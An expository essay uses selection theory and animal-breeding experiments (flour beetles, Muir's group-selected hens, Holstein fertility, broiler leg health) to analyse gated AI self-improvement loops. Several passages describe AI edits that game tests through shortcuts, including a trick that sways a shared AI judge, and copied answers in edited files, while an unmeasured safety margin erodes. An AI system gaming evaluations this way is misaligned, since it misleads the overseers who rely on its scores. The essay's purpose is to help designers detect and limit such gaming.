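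A shared budget does not always produce a negative covariance, however. Suppose animals differ both in their total energy, T, and in the share of it, a, that they spend on production, with the rest going to defence. If T and a vary independently, the covariance between production and defence is

ā(1 − ā)V_T − V_a(T̄² + V_T)

Here ā and T̄ are the averages of a and T, and V_a and V_T are their variances. Suppose the total averages 10 units and the share averages one half, with an SD of 0.1. If totals have an SD of 1 unit, the covariance is 0.25 − 1.01 = −0.76. If they have an SD of 3 units, it is 2.25 − 1.09 = +1.16. In the second case, animals with plenty of energy do better on both traits, although every animal still has to divide its energy between them.

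Measured genetic correlations give little support for a general rule that traits trade off. Chang, Moiron and colleagues (2024), in *What is the meta‐analytic evidence for life‐history trade‐offs …?*, used data from 151 studies of non-domesticated animals. On average, survival was positively genetically correlated with growth, fertility and other traits, although they had expected genes that improve survival to reduce those traits. The traits other than survival showed no overall genetic correlation with one another.

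This result is weaker evidence about farm animals under intense selection. Chang and colleagues excluded domesticated animals and measurements taken under extreme conditions such as starvation, when a trade-off might be easiest to see. They also note that laboratory animals often get as much food as they want. Still, their findings mean we can't assume the sign of the covariance between two traits merely because both need the same resource.

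An AI agent with a fixed number of steps must similarly divide them between working on a task and checking its work. Edits that only move steps from checking to working will tend to raise performance and lower reliability, while edits that remove wasted steps can improve both. Which kind of edit is more common depends on the system and on the process that proposes them.

### How a second gate affects an unmeasured trait

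An example shows what a second gate can do. An AI loop measures performance and safety, each with a variance of 1 and a heritability of 0.5. The two traits are unrelated in both their measured values and their heritable parts. No gate tests a third trait, U, which has a genetic covariance of −0.2 with performance.

Suppose first that the loop has only a performance gate, which keeps the top 20% of candidates. The selected candidates average 1.40 SD above the mean on performance. Performance therefore improves by 0.5 × 1.40 = 0.70, and U changes by −0.2 × 1.40 = −0.28.

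The designer now adds a safety gate but still accepts 20% of candidates overall. If the two gates are equally strict, 44.7% of candidates pass each one, and the selection differential is 0.88 SD on each score. Performance improves by 0.44. U changes by 0.88 × (−0.2 + c), where c is the genetic covariance between U and safety.

| Gates | Covariance of U with safety | Gain in performance | Change in U | Loss of U per unit of performance gained |
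|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance only | no effect | 0.70 | −0.28 | 0.40 |
| Performance and safety | +0.2 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Performance and safety | 0 | 0.44 | −0.18 | 0.40 |
| Performance and safety | −0.2 | 0.44 | −0.35 | 0.80 |

When U has a covariance of 0.2 with safety, the second gate protects U completely. When the covariance is −0.2, the second gate increases the loss of U, even though the designer added the gate for safety and the safety score is rising.

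When U is unrelated to safety, the safety gate slows the loss of U from 0.28 to 0.18 a round, but it slows performance gains in the same proportion. The loop needs about 1.6 rounds to gain the 0.70 in performance that it gained in one without the gate, and by then U has fallen by the same 0.28. If the designer generates more candidates so that the performance gate can still keep its top 20%, U again falls by 0.28 a round.

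A developer who compares gates by the loss per round can therefore reach the wrong conclusion. Comparing systems at equal performance shows whether the second gate has changed the trade-off or only delayed it.

A positive covariance with safety does not guarantee enough protection for U either. If the covariance is only +0.1, the selection differential on safety must be twice the differential on performance to keep U constant. With a performance gate that keeps the top 20%, the safety gate would have to pass only about one candidate in 150. A safety floor that 95% of candidates clear has a selection differential of 0.11 SD, so even with a covariance of +0.2, it restores only 0.02 of the 0.28 that U loses each round.

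Margin may be hard to protect because a test that checks only for harm passes any candidate that still has at least one working safeguard. If every candidate has one, they all pass, so the test result has no covariance with margin.

### Shortcuts that work on one test or on both

The same equations apply to shortcuts. Suppose a test score is the sum of real quality, with a variance of 0.8, and gaming, the part that comes from shortcuts, with a variance of 0.2. The two parts are unrelated, and both are fully heritable, since an accepted edit keeps its shortcut as well as its real improvement. Acceptance depends only on their sum, so the gate can't select on either part separately.

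With one gate, each unit of selection differential adds 0.8 units of quality and 0.2 units of gaming, or 0.25 units of gaming per unit of quality. A stricter gate increases both gains but does not change their ratio.

Suppose the designer adds a second test of a different quality, such as factual accuracy if the first test measures coding. If each test has its own trick, each gate acts as before and the ratio on each test stays at 0.25.

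The ratio of gaming to quality rises if one trick works on both tests, as it might when the same AI judge grades both and can be swayed by confident wording. Let β be the strength of direct selection on each score. Quality on either test rises by 0.8β, because only that test selects for it, while gaming rises by 0.2β + 0.2β = 0.4β, because both tests select for it. The system gains 0.5 units of gaming for each unit of quality on one test, twice as much as before.

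A second test can also measure the same quality as the first, as two coding tests with different tasks and graders might. If each test has its own trick, both tests select for quality but only one selects for each trick, so the ratio on each test falls to 0.125. The table gives the gains in one round when the loop accepts 20% of candidates overall.

| Tests | Quality gained on each test | Gaming gained on each test | Gaming per unit of quality |
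|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Two qualities, separate tricks | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Two qualities, one shared trick | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| One quality, separate tricks | 1.16 | 0.15 | 0.125 |

With a shared trick, gaming increases by 0.33, compared with 0.28 with a single gate. It accounts for a third of the rise in each score, up from a fifth. The loop improves two qualities instead of one, and if a designer adds those gains together, gaming is still a quarter of the total. But someone who uses the coding score to judge coding ability will be misled more than with a single gate.

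The effect grows with the number of tests. Five tests of different qualities that share one trick give 1.25 units of gaming for each unit of quality on any one test. Five tests of the same quality with separate tricks give only 0.05 for each trick. Adding thresholds therefore works best against gaming when the tests measure the same quality but have different weaknesses. Testing more qualities with the same grader can make gaming worse.

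In every case the ratio also depends on what the proposals contain. With one gate, it is the variance of gaming divided by the variance of quality. Suppose a loop has already found most of the easy improvements, and the variance of quality among new proposals falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while the variance of gaming stays at 0.2. The ratio then rises from 0.25 to 1, although the gate has not changed.

A designer can also test for a known trick directly. In HarnessEvolve, Jiang and colleagues inspected edited files for copied answers. Such a check makes that trick a measured trait and selects against it, regardless of how the edit affects performance scores. It protects against other tricks only if they tend to occur in the same edits.

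### The restricted selection index

Breeders can hold a trait constant while improving others by using a restricted selection index, which Kempthorne and Nordskog introduced in 1959. It adds to an ordinary index the condition that the weights make the covariance between the index and the inherited part of the protected trait zero. Ranking on the index then favours neither high nor low inherited values of that trait, so by the identity, selection leaves its average unchanged. Among the weights that meet this condition, the breeder uses those that give the largest gain in total merit.

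In the invented dairy herd, milk yield and fertility have measured variances of 4 and 6 and a measured covariance of 2. Their genetic variances are 1 and 2, and their genetic covariance is −1. When the two traits are equally valuable, keeping the top 20% of cows on the ordinary index raises fertility by 1.57 units but lowers milk yield by 0.94, for a total gain of 0.63.

A breeder who can't afford to lose milk needs weights b₁ for milk and b₂ for fertility that satisfy

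1 × b₁ − 1 × b₂ = 0

The numbers in this equation are milk's genetic variance and its genetic covariance with fertility. Any equal weights satisfy it, so the restricted index is milk plus fertility. Its SD is √(4 + 6 + 2 × 2) = 3.74. When breeders keep 20% of the animals, milk does not change and fertility rises by 1.40 × (2 − 1)/3.74 = 0.37 units. The restriction reduces the total gain by about 40%.

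Later versions let breeders set targets other than zero. Itoh and Yamada compare three indexes that improve chosen traits in fixed proportions, for example two units of one trait for every unit of another, and prove them equivalent.

Sometimes no set of weights can do what the breeder wants. Gaydos and colleagues use the term genetic constraint for a combination of traits that has no genetic variation, so selection can't change it. If every gene that raised milk yield by one unit lowered fertility by exactly one unit, the sum of the two traits would have no genetic variation. A restricted index that held fertility constant would then produce no gain in milk. In an AI loop, the equivalent would be a set of proposals in which every gain in speed reduces checking by a fixed amount. No acceptance rule could then increase speed without reducing checking, so the developer would have to change how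 the system generates proposals.

A restricted index also depends on accurate estimates of the genetic covariances used to calculate it. If the true covariance between milk and fertility is −1.2 rather than −1, the same index lowers milk yield by 0.07 units each generation. Selection experiments have tested how well such restrictions work in real animals.

A breeder can't predict how selection will change a trait whose genetic covariances with the selected traits are unknown. Suppose nobody has studied hoof strength in the same herd. Selecting on the index of milk plus fertility changes hoof strength by 0.37 × (c₁ + c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are its genetic covariances with milk and fertility. If c₂ is +0.1, hoof strength falls by 0.11 units when c₁ is −0.4 and rises by 0.19 when c₁ is +0.4. Records of milk and fertility look the same in both cases, so the breeder can't learn which is true from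 any amount of data on those two traits.

However, a breeder who has estimated c₁ and c₂ in a separate study can record only milk and fertility and still choose index weights that make the predicted change in hoof strength zero. An AI developer could likewise audit a random sample of proposed edits for margin, estimate the covariances between margin and the test scores, and use them to set the weights. Distinguishing a correlation of −0.2 from zero with reasonable confidence takes roughly 100 edits, or more if the audit is noisy. The method works only for a trait that someone has thought of and found a way to audit at least once.

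### What the predictions assume

The Robertson–Price identity always holds, but the predictions from G P⁻¹ S need stronger assumptions. The simplest is that all traits follow normal distributions. The expected inherited value of each trait is then a linear function of the scores, and the same slopes apply at any threshold.

*Response to Selection for continuous traits* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) shows how predictions of the response to selection can fail when inherited values aren't normally distributed. In a simulation of a million parents, the inherited values fell into two groups, but the trait still looked roughly bell-shaped once environmental effects were added. The response divided by the selection differential should have equalled the heritability at every cut-off, but it changed as the cut-off moved. A developer can't rule out this problem by checking that scores look normal, because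 the inherited values behind them may not be. Selection itself also pushes the distribution of inherited values away from normal.

The straight-line assumption is dangerous for rare shortcuts because it underestimates how common they will be among accepted edits. Suppose 2% of edits contain a trick that adds 3 SD to their scores, while scores otherwise follow a standard normal distribution. A gate accepts the top 5%. The straight-line formula predicts that about 15% of accepted edits will contain the trick. The correct share is 35%, because 88% of the edits with the trick pass, compared with 3% of the others. The formula uses an average slope over all candidates, but the trick has most of its effect near the top of the range, where the cutoff lies.

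The predictions over many rounds also assume constant variances and covariances, but these change in living populations, as the Bulmer effect shows. Chebib and Guillaume (2021), in *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, note that selection, mutation and migration may all alter genetic correlations, whether these come from shared genes or linked ones. A breeder therefore has to re-estimate the covariances periodically.

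AI loops can change the relationships between traits much faster than breeding can. When a developer replaces the underlying model, an instruction that used to improve performance at the expense of checking may improve both, or neither. An estimate of how margin varies with the test scores applies only to one model, one set of tests and one way of generating proposals. If any of these changes, the developer needs a new audit before relying on the old weights.

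## Selection experiments on laboratory and farm animals

Researchers have tested the theory of selection on several traits by applying a known selection rule to living populations for several generations. Many of these experiments use fruit flies or flour beetles, which breed quickly and cost little to keep. Experiments on farm animals take longer, but one on laying hens is directly relevant to shortcuts.

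### What a control line shows

Suppose a researcher selects mice for weight over ten generations, and their average rises from 25 to 31 grams. Selection may have caused the rise, but the feed may also have improved, or an infection may have died out. Comparing the weights before and after can't separate these causes.

A control line shows how much of a change is due to selection. The researcher keeps a second population from the same stock in the same conditions and picks its parents at random. If the selected mice go from 25 to 31 grams while the control mice go from 25 to 29, selection added only 2 of the 6 grams. The control can also reveal gains that a before-and-after comparison would miss. If the selected mice stay at 25 grams while the control mice fall to 23, selection has again added 2 grams.

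Small populations also drift, because chance decides which genes a few parents pass on. After t generations with N parents in each, drift has added to the variance of a line's average by roughly t/N times the genetic variance. With 20 parents, ten generations and a heritability of 0.5, the SD of the line's average due to drift is about half the trait's SD. The control line drifts too, so the difference between the selected and control lines has an SD of about 0.7 trait SDs. Researchers therefore run several copies of each line where they can.

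For an AI loop, the nearest equivalent to an unselected control line is a second loop that accepts proposals at random, at the same rate as the gate. Testing both loops' final versions on the same fresh tasks would show what the gate contributed. Comparing the gated loop's final version with its starting version mixes the gate's effect with the average effect of the proposals.

### Culling several traits in maize and beetles

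In a field trial in North Lombok, Indonesia, Sudika, Muliarta and colleagues compared tandem selection with independent culling over three cycles of maize breeding. They selected for grain yield and for fresh plant weight, a sign that the plant stays green. They then grew the selected populations in three blocks alongside the original population, as a control for differences in soil and weather.

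| Gain per cycle | Tandem selection | Independent culling |
|---|---|---|
| Grain yield (g per plant) | 2.19 | 2.74 |
| Fresh plant weight (g per plant) | 6.86 | 13.77 |

Culling improved both traits more than tandem selection did, as Hazel and Lush predicted. For two equal, unrelated traits with 20% of candidates kept, culling should gain about a quarter more than tandem selection on each trait. The advantage in grain yield was 25%, but plant weight rose twice as fast under culling. Three cycles don't divide evenly between two traits, so tandem selection probably spent fewer cycles on one of them, which may explain part of the gap in plant weight. The trial did not include a selection index.

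A beetle experiment comes closer to testing how a conjunctive gate affects traits it doesn't screen. In *Simultaneous selection for two correlated traits in Tribolium*, Bell and Burris (1973) culled flour beetles on larval weight at 13 days and on pupal weight for nine generations. They selected for all four combinations of high and low weight at the two stages, with replicate lines. They also recorded four traits that played no part in the culling, including adult weight and time to pupation.

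The responses of both the selected and the unselected traits agreed with theory only after Bell and Burris adjusted the predictions for changes in the variances and covariances during the experiment. Heritability fell in every selected population. The result therefore supports the equations when their inputs are up to date, but gives less support to a nine-generation forecast made from the starting values.

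The genetic correlation between the two weights began at +0.55 and did not detectably change, even in the lines where the weights were selected in opposite directions to break it. Sheridan and Barker (1974), in *Two-trait Selection and the Genetic Correlation II*, report that geneticists generally expected, on little experimental evidence, that selecting two traits in the same direction would make their correlation more negative and selecting them in opposite directions would make it more positive. The beetle results don't rule out a small change. The starting estimate had a standard error of 0.12, so a 9% shift, the size Batista and colleagues simulated for culling at low accuracy, would have been too small to detect.

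D. J. Finney, who generalized Young's formulas in 1962, warned that they tend to overestimate gains once selection has made the trait distributions clearly non-normal.

### Traits that selection ignored

Theory predicts that selection will not change an ignored trait that has no genetic covariance with the selected traits. Campo and Turrado (2000), in *Experimental study of the efficiency of a reduced index in Tribolium*, tested an index that left out such a trait. They selected one line of beetles on an index that included egg mass, and another on the same index without it. Egg mass is highly heritable in these beetles but has almost no correlation with the other two traits in the index, pupal length and adult weight.

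The two lines differed significantly in egg mass but not in pupal length or adult weight. Leaving egg mass out of the index lost the improvement that selection could have made in it, with no clear benefit to the other two traits. Realized heritability, the response divided by the selection differential, was 0.63 with the full index and 0.37 with the reduced one. The second estimate has a standard error of 0.16, so the difference in egg mass is firmer evidence than the difference in heritability.

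Other unselected traits have changed greatly. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* (Rauw, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) collects examples from animal behaviour. Mice selected to attack quickly built more nests than mice selected to attack slowly. When other researchers selected mice for nest-building, the mice bred to build more were also more aggressive. Rats selected for calm behaviour in a brightly lit runway were more aggressive than rats selected for timidity.

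These comparisons are between two lines selected in opposite directions, so an unselected control line is needed to show which one changed. Mice selected for running on a wheel explored more than unselected control mice and took more risks when approaching a new object.

A correlated response can differ in direction between populations. Rauw and colleagues describe two sets of chickens selected on feather pecking, the habit of pecking at other birds' feathers. In one set, researchers judged that the high-pecking line responded actively to stress and the low-pecking line passively. In the other, high-pecking birds froze more and moved less in an open space, which suggests a passive response. Knowing that a breeder had selected for pecking was not enough to predict how the birds would react to stress.

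### Why correlated responses are harder to predict

The theory of correlated responses predicts that, in standard units, selecting on trait 1 should change trait 2 exactly as much as selecting on trait 2 changes trait 1. Some experiments fit this well, such as one on wing and thorax length in fruit flies, but many did not. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966) tried to explain why in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*.

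Falconer selected some mice for growth on rich feed and others for growth on poor feed, then measured how each group grew on the other diet. Growth on each diet counts as a separate trait. For the first four generations, the two sets of responses gave estimates of 0.67 and 0.65 for the genetic correlation between the traits. For generations 5 to 13, the estimates were 1.25 and −0.02. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the values used in the formula for estimating it no longer described the mice.

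Chance explains some of these failures, particularly when the true correlation is weak and drift can outweigh it. But Bohren and colleagues thought asymmetry was too common for chance alone to explain. They built a computer model with four genes, of which one affects only trait 1, one affects only trait 2, one raises both, and one raises trait 1 while lowering trait 2. The program kept the top 40% of individuals in each of nine generations.

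In one run, all the genes had equal effects. Each variant that raised trait 1 started at a frequency of 0.5, except the trade-off gene's variant, which started at 0.2. Although the starting covariance was the same, selecting for trait 1 lowered trait 2 by 0.39 SD, while selecting for trait 2 raised trait 1 by 0.38 SD.

Gene frequencies explain this. If a variant has frequency q and changes each trait by one unit, the gene contributes 2q(1 − q) to the covariance, positive if the variant raises both traits and negative if it raises one and lowers the other. The table covers the same starting population until the frequency of the variant that raises both traits has risen from 0.5 to 0.8.

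| Population | Gene that raises both traits | Trade-off gene | Genetic covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | frequency 0.5, adds 0.50 | frequency 0.2, subtracts 0.32 | +0.18 |
| After selection for trait 1 | frequency 0.8, adds 0.32 | frequency 0.5, subtracts 0.50 | −0.18 |
| After selection for trait 2 | frequency 0.8, adds 0.32 | frequency 0.06, subtracts 0.11 | +0.21 |

Selection for trait 1 makes the rare variant of the trade-off gene common. Individuals then differ more in that gene, and the covariance between the two traits turns negative. Selection for trait 2 nearly eliminates the variant and, with it, most of the trade-off.

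The genetic variance of trait 1 changes much less. Three genes contribute to it, all positively, and selection for trait 1 reduces their total by 14%, from 1.32 to 1.14, while the covariance reverses sign. A direct response depends on the variance, which is a sum of positive terms. A correlated response depends on the covariance, which is often a small difference between larger positive and negative terms, or a sum over fewer genes, so the same changes in gene frequency alter it by a larger proportion.

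The change is faster in the model than in real traits, because real traits depend on many genes and each one shifts more slowly. With 100 genes of each kind instead of one, the asymmetry in the early generations would be between a tenth and a hundredth as large, but it would still develop later.

Predictions of direct responses also become unreliable as selection changes the genetic variance, but Bohren and colleagues expect them to stay valid for much longer than predictions of correlated responses. *Two-way selection for body weight in Tribolium on two levels of nutrition* describes a beetle experiment by McNary and Bell in which pupal weight responded to direct selection as predicted at two levels of humidity, but the correlated response was unexpectedly asymmetrical.

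The size of a covariance is therefore not enough to predict a correlated response over many generations. Bohren and colleagues conclude that a breeder must also know which genes contribute to it, or estimate it again in each generation. An AI developer who knows only that past edits left margin unchanged on average has the same problem. Those edits may have had no effect on margin, or helpful and harmful edits may have cancelled out. If the gate then favours the harmful ones, margin will start to fall.

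### Holding one trait still

A restricted index uses an estimated covariance to improve one trait while holding another constant. *Experimental comparison of restricted selection index and restricted independent culling levels* (Campo and Villanueva, 1987) compared such an index with thresholds chosen for the same purpose. Campo and Villanueva ran two replicated experiments on flour beetles, each lasting one generation, and kept 10% of the beetles.

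The first experiment aimed to raise adult weight without changing pupal weight. The two weights have a strong positive genetic correlation, so this meant selecting against their tendency to change together. The second aimed to increase egg-laying without changing adult weight, two traits with a weaker positive correlation.

| Experiment | Trait to hold still | Target trait under the index | Target trait under culling |
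|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pupal weight: no significant change | Adult weight rose | Adult weight fell |
| 2 | Adult weight: no significant change | Egg-laying rose | Egg-laying rose, but less |

Both methods kept the restricted trait constant. The index did better on the target trait, and the difference was clear in the first experiment, but Campo and Villanueva judged the two methods similar in the second.

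The difference between the two rules partly explains the first result. The index can favour beetles that are heavy as adults for their weight as pupae. Separate thresholds accept only beetles above a fixed adult weight and below a fixed pupal weight, and when the two weights are closely correlated, few beetles meet both conditions by much. Correctly placed thresholds should still have produced a small gain, so the fall in adult weight was probably due to chance or imperfect estimates.

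A restriction is also easiest to meet over one generation, because selection has had little time to change the covariance. A change too small to detect in one generation can still build up over ten.

The estimates may be wrong from the start. Campo and Velasco (1989) deliberately used inaccurate genetic correlations to build several kinds of index for flour beetles. Underestimating the correlation seemed to harm a desired-gains index, which aims for a set amount of change in each trait, more than it harmed an ordinary index. A designer who promises a particular result for each trait can't offset a shortfall in one with a gain in another, so keeping the promise depends on accurate estimates.

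### Muir's laying hens

Adding thresholds is one way to deal with a shortcut. An experiment on hens shows another, which is to change what the test measures.

The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson points out that the number of eggs a hen lays in a shared cage depends partly on the other hens, even though her eggs can be counted separately. A hen may lay more because she is healthy and efficient, or because she drives her cage-mates away from the food.

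Suppose nine hens share a cage and each would normally lay 200 eggs a year. One is a bully who guards the feed, so she lays 210 while each of the other eight lays 195. A breeder who picks the best layer picks the bully, although her behavior reduces the cage's total by 30 eggs. If her descendants inherit the habit and fill a cage, each gains 10 eggs and loses 5 to each of eight rivals, so selection on individual egg counts has lowered production to 170 eggs per hen.

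*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a programme, begun in 1982, that scored whole cages of hens. Each cage held the daughters of one cock, and Muir kept or rejected each family as a group, based on its survival and egg production. He left a second line, with about the same number of breeders, unselected and housed its hens one to a cage.

Keeping relatives together was important. One bully in a cage of nine unrelated hens lowers the average by only about 3 eggs, and her eight victims are penalised along with her, whereas the average falls by 30 if all nine hens carry the habit. The difference would be smaller with real sisters, which don't all inherit the same genes, but grouping families still makes harmful behaviour count against the birds that carry the genes for it.

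| Selected line, in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen (kg) | 5.1 | 13.4 |

Most of the increase in eggs came from hens surviving longer. At the original laying rate, 348 days of survival would give about 181 eggs. The faster laying rate accounts for the rest of the rise to 237. Individual eggs did not get heavier.

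By generation 6, 8.8% of hens from the selected line died in shared cages, about the same as the 9.1% of unselected hens that died when housed alone. Farmers commonly trim hens' beaks to limit injuries from pecking, and Muir inferred that trimming would not have further reduced deaths in the selected line.

This is the clearest case in breeding of changing a test to remove the reward for a shortcut. A breeder could instead have kept the individual egg count and added a limit on aggression, but someone would have had to watch the birds, and the limit would have caught only harm the observer recognised. The cage score reflects any behaviour that reduces egg production or survival, whether or not anyone has identified it, but it still misses suffering that affects neither.

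Muir's programme had one line selected by groups and one unselected line. No line was selected on individual output, so the experiment shows that group selection was followed by a large improvement, but not how badly individual selection would have done in the same cages. Popular accounts claim more than this. In Prosocial World's retelling (2016), for example, the most productive hen from each cage became a parent of the next generation. Family averages are also a better guide than single birds to any trait with low heritability, so group scoring might have helped even if no hen had harmed another.

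The control line was also limited because its hens lived alone. Comparison with them could reveal a change in feed or disease that affected all the birds, but not a change in how well the shared cages worked. A control in the same cages would have been especially useful because survival improved so quickly, with most of the gain coming by the third generation, which surprised Muir.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) later compared the behaviour of the selected line after seven generations with that of the unselected line and a commercial strain. The researchers kept each stock in both single-hen cages and cages of 12, with 48 units of each type per stock, and did not trim the hens' beaks. The cages can't explain a difference between stocks in the same housing, and a difference that appears only in the shared cages points to how the hens treat one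 another.

The same kind of shortcut can arise when several AI agents share a fixed amount of computing time. An edit that makes one agent take more than its share may raise that agent's score and slow the others down. A gate that tests each agent separately would accept the edit, but one that scores the whole group's completed work would count the delay against it.

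## Records from breeding programmes

Breeding companies and dairy farmers have records on far more animals than any laboratory, often going back decades. But they rarely keep an unselected control line, and they change feed, housing and veterinary care while they select, so genetic changes are harder to isolate.

Farm animals have suffered many side effects of selection for output. As van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021) explain in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare of livestock*, breeders concentrated on profitable, easily recorded traits, such as growth, and neglected health and welfare traits that were harder or more expensive to record.

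### Milk and fertility in Holstein cattle

Between 1964 and 2004, the yearly milk yield of the average US Holstein cow rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg. Over the same period, the time cows took to conceive increased by about 30 days. The national evaluation of breeding stock did not cover cow fertility until 2003.

Changes in farming could explain both trends. The University of Minnesota can test this because it has kept an unselected line of Holsteins since 1964, under the same management as a line selected for milk. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the unselected line's milk yield and fertility stayed the same for 40 years, while the selected line followed the national trend on both traits. Selection therefore caused most of the fall in fertility, although nobody was selecting against fertility.

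The comparison does not show how the genes had this effect. Cows bred for milk may run short of energy on the same feed, as resource allocation theory predicts. If so, a richer diet might have prevented some of the loss.

The usual US measure of cow fertility is the daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. One percentage point corresponds to about four days in the time a cow takes to conceive, so a 30-day delay lowers the rate by about 7.5 points. The heritability of this trait is only about 4%, but selecting for a genetically correlated trait can still change it. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* gives a genetic correlation of about 0.35 between milk yield and the number of days a cow takes to conceive.

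Ma and colleagues also looked for the genetic changes behind the decline. They compared 45,878 DNA markers in cattle representing the 1964 stock and in modern cows, and found that about 40% had changed in frequency by at least 10 percentage points. Across the genome, marker effects on milk yield and pregnancy rate had a correlation of −0.27. Among the regions that selection had changed most, the correlation was −0.30 in those containing or near known fertility genes and −0.21 in the rest.

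Ma and colleagues conclude that some harmful fertility variants spread because they lay close to variants that raised milk yield. The difference between −0.30 and −0.21 supports this only modestly, because the selected regions together had the same correlation as the whole genome. Variants that affect both traits directly would also produce a negative correlation.

A variant of the gene *DGAT1* shows what happens when a breeding programme starts to measure both sides of a trade-off. The variant raises the fat in a cow's milk but lowers the yields of milk and protein. Its frequency rose from 7% in the 1964 stock to 29% in bulls born between 1975 and 1985, when national evaluations mainly covered milk and fat. The evaluations included protein from 1977 for bulls and from 1985 for cows. The variant's frequency then stopped rising and is now 23%.

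### What happened after fertility entered the index

The first US economic index for dairy cattle, introduced in 1971, combined only milk and fat. In 1994, its successor gave 20% of its weight to productive life, which measures how long a cow stays in the herd. This gave fertility some indirect protection, because farmers tend to remove cows that fail to conceive. VanRaden and Seykora (2003) announced in *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit* that pregnancy rate itself was being added, with a weight of 7%.

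The 2003 formula ranked recent bulls almost exactly as the old one had, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two scores. But a small change in ranking can be enough to reverse a slow decline. Two scores this similar can still differ by up to about 0.2 in their correlations with a third trait, so if the old score had a correlation of −0.1 with fertility, the new one could have a correlation as high as +0.1.

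When heritability is 4%, a cow's own pregnancy record is a poor guide to her genes, so culling infertile cows would produce little genetic improvement. The evaluation instead averages records over many relatives. If a bull has 100 daughters by different mothers, their average fertility accounts for about half the variance in his genetic merit, whereas a single record on one animal accounts for 4% of the variance in that animal's merit. Selection on the index can therefore improve fertility, which a threshold on individual records would barely change.

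Fertility recovered, though not through breeding alone. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* notes that measured pregnancy rates have risen faster than genetic merit since 2000. One reason is timed insemination, in which farmers use hormones to synchronize the cows' cycles, so they no longer have to notice when each cow is in heat. Genes still matter under these programmes. In herds that managed all their cows the same way, first-calf cows in the top quarter for genetic merit became pregnant after 165 days, compared with 195 days for those in the bottom quarter.

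Denmark, Finland and Sweden added fertility to their index in 1994, nine years before the United States. *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports that the genetic trend for fertility in Nordic Holstein bulls has since risen.

The latest US figures are less encouraging. *Genetic Base Change Resources* (2025), from CDCB, the council that runs the national evaluations, compares cows born in 2020 with those born in 2015. It estimates the genetic change from the animals' breeding values and attributes the rest of the measured change to the environment. The table gives the results for Holsteins.

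| Trait | Measured change | Genetic change | Environmental change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy rate (points) | +0.72 | −0.42 | +1.14 |
| Cow conception rate per insemination (points) | +3.20 | +0.90 | +2.30 |
| Heifer conception rate per insemination (points) | +0.75 | +1.88 | −1.13 |
| Productive life (months) | +1.39 | +4.62 | −3.23 |
| Milk (pounds) | +793 | +1,504 | −711 |

Pregnancy rates rose on farms while genetic merit for pregnancy rate fell. It fell in all six breeds that CDCB covers, most in Ayrshires, by 1.98 points. But the Holstein decline is less than half as fast as the average between 1964 and 2004, and the breed's genetic merit for conception rate and productive life improved.

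The genetic figures may understate the problem because they aren't yet adjusted for inbreeding, which can reduce fertility. CDCB's *2025 Genetic Base Change* (2025) notes that inbreeding increased during those five years, especially among Holsteins.

An AI team could be misled in the same way. Suppose the team adds automatic retries to the system around an agent, and completed tasks rise from 80% to 90%. The accepted edits may meanwhile have made the agent less likely to succeed on its first attempt. The team could detect this loss by running the old and new agents with the same number of retries.

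The index's weight on pregnancy rate rose to 11% in 2010 and has since fallen to 3%, with about another 3% on conception rates in cows and heifers (USDA, 2025). USDA expects selection on the current index to lower the breeding value for pregnancy rate by about 0.2 points per decade, while raising cow conception rate by 2.2 points and productive life by 7.7 months.

USDA reduced the weight on pregnancy rate partly because it moved some of that trait's value to conception rate. Under timed insemination, farmers decide when to breed a cow, so USDA reasons that some differences in pregnancy rate now reflect management rather than fertility.

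Breeders can choose an index that suits their needs. Farmers who feed cows on pasture need them to calve at the right time of year, so USDA's grazing index values a point of pregnancy rate at $17.30, compared with $6 in the main index. The grazing index has a slightly positive correlation with pregnancy rate, while the main index has a slightly negative one. Neither assigns a monetary value to animal welfare, so better welfare counts only when it also raises profit.

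### Leg health in broiler chickens

Many broilers (chickens raised for meat) have had painful leg disorders as breeders selected for faster growth. The breeding company Aviagen combined a hard cull on leg health with a selection index. In *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines*, Kapell, Hill and colleagues (2012) analysed the records of three lines, each covering 1.0 to 2.3 million birds. Five of the six authors worked for Aviagen.

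A trained team weighed each bird at five or six weeks of age and inspected its legs. The company excluded any bird with deformed long bones or crooked toes from the breeding programme, whatever its weight. Males that passed and had good breeding values for performance then had a low-intensity X-ray for tibial dyschondroplasia, a mass of abnormal cartilage in the shin bone. The company also rejected any bird with this condition. Among the birds that passed, it used relatives' records to identify families prone to leg problems.

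The programme thus combined a conjunctive gate with an index, and it ran the cheaper test first. Over the 25 years, long-bone deformities fell by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points a year, or roughly 15 to 22 points in total. Crooked toes and hock burn, a skin inflammation on the leg, declined mainly in the first decade and then stayed rare. Meanwhile, the birds' weight at selection rose by 34 to 39 g a year.

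This was better than geneticists had expected. In 1984, Mercer and Hill studied the same three lines and predicted that programmes selecting for weight would at best keep leg defects from increasing. The genetic correlations between weight and the four leg problems were all unfavourable, ranging from 0.09 to 0.37.

The trade-off was hard to see in the birds themselves. Those with long-bone deformities tended to be slightly lighter than healthy birds, although genes for greater weight tended to increase deformities. Birds in poor condition probably grew less and had worse legs, so shared luck hid the genetic trade-off, as it did in the invented dairy herd.

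The estimates from Kapell and colleagues can be used to calculate roughly what the cull could have done alone. In line A, 12.9% of birds had deformed long bones. Removing them all gives a selection differential of 12.9 percentage points. With a heritability of 0.068, the expected reduction is 0.88 points per generation, or about 1.2 points a year at the recent rate of four generations in three years.

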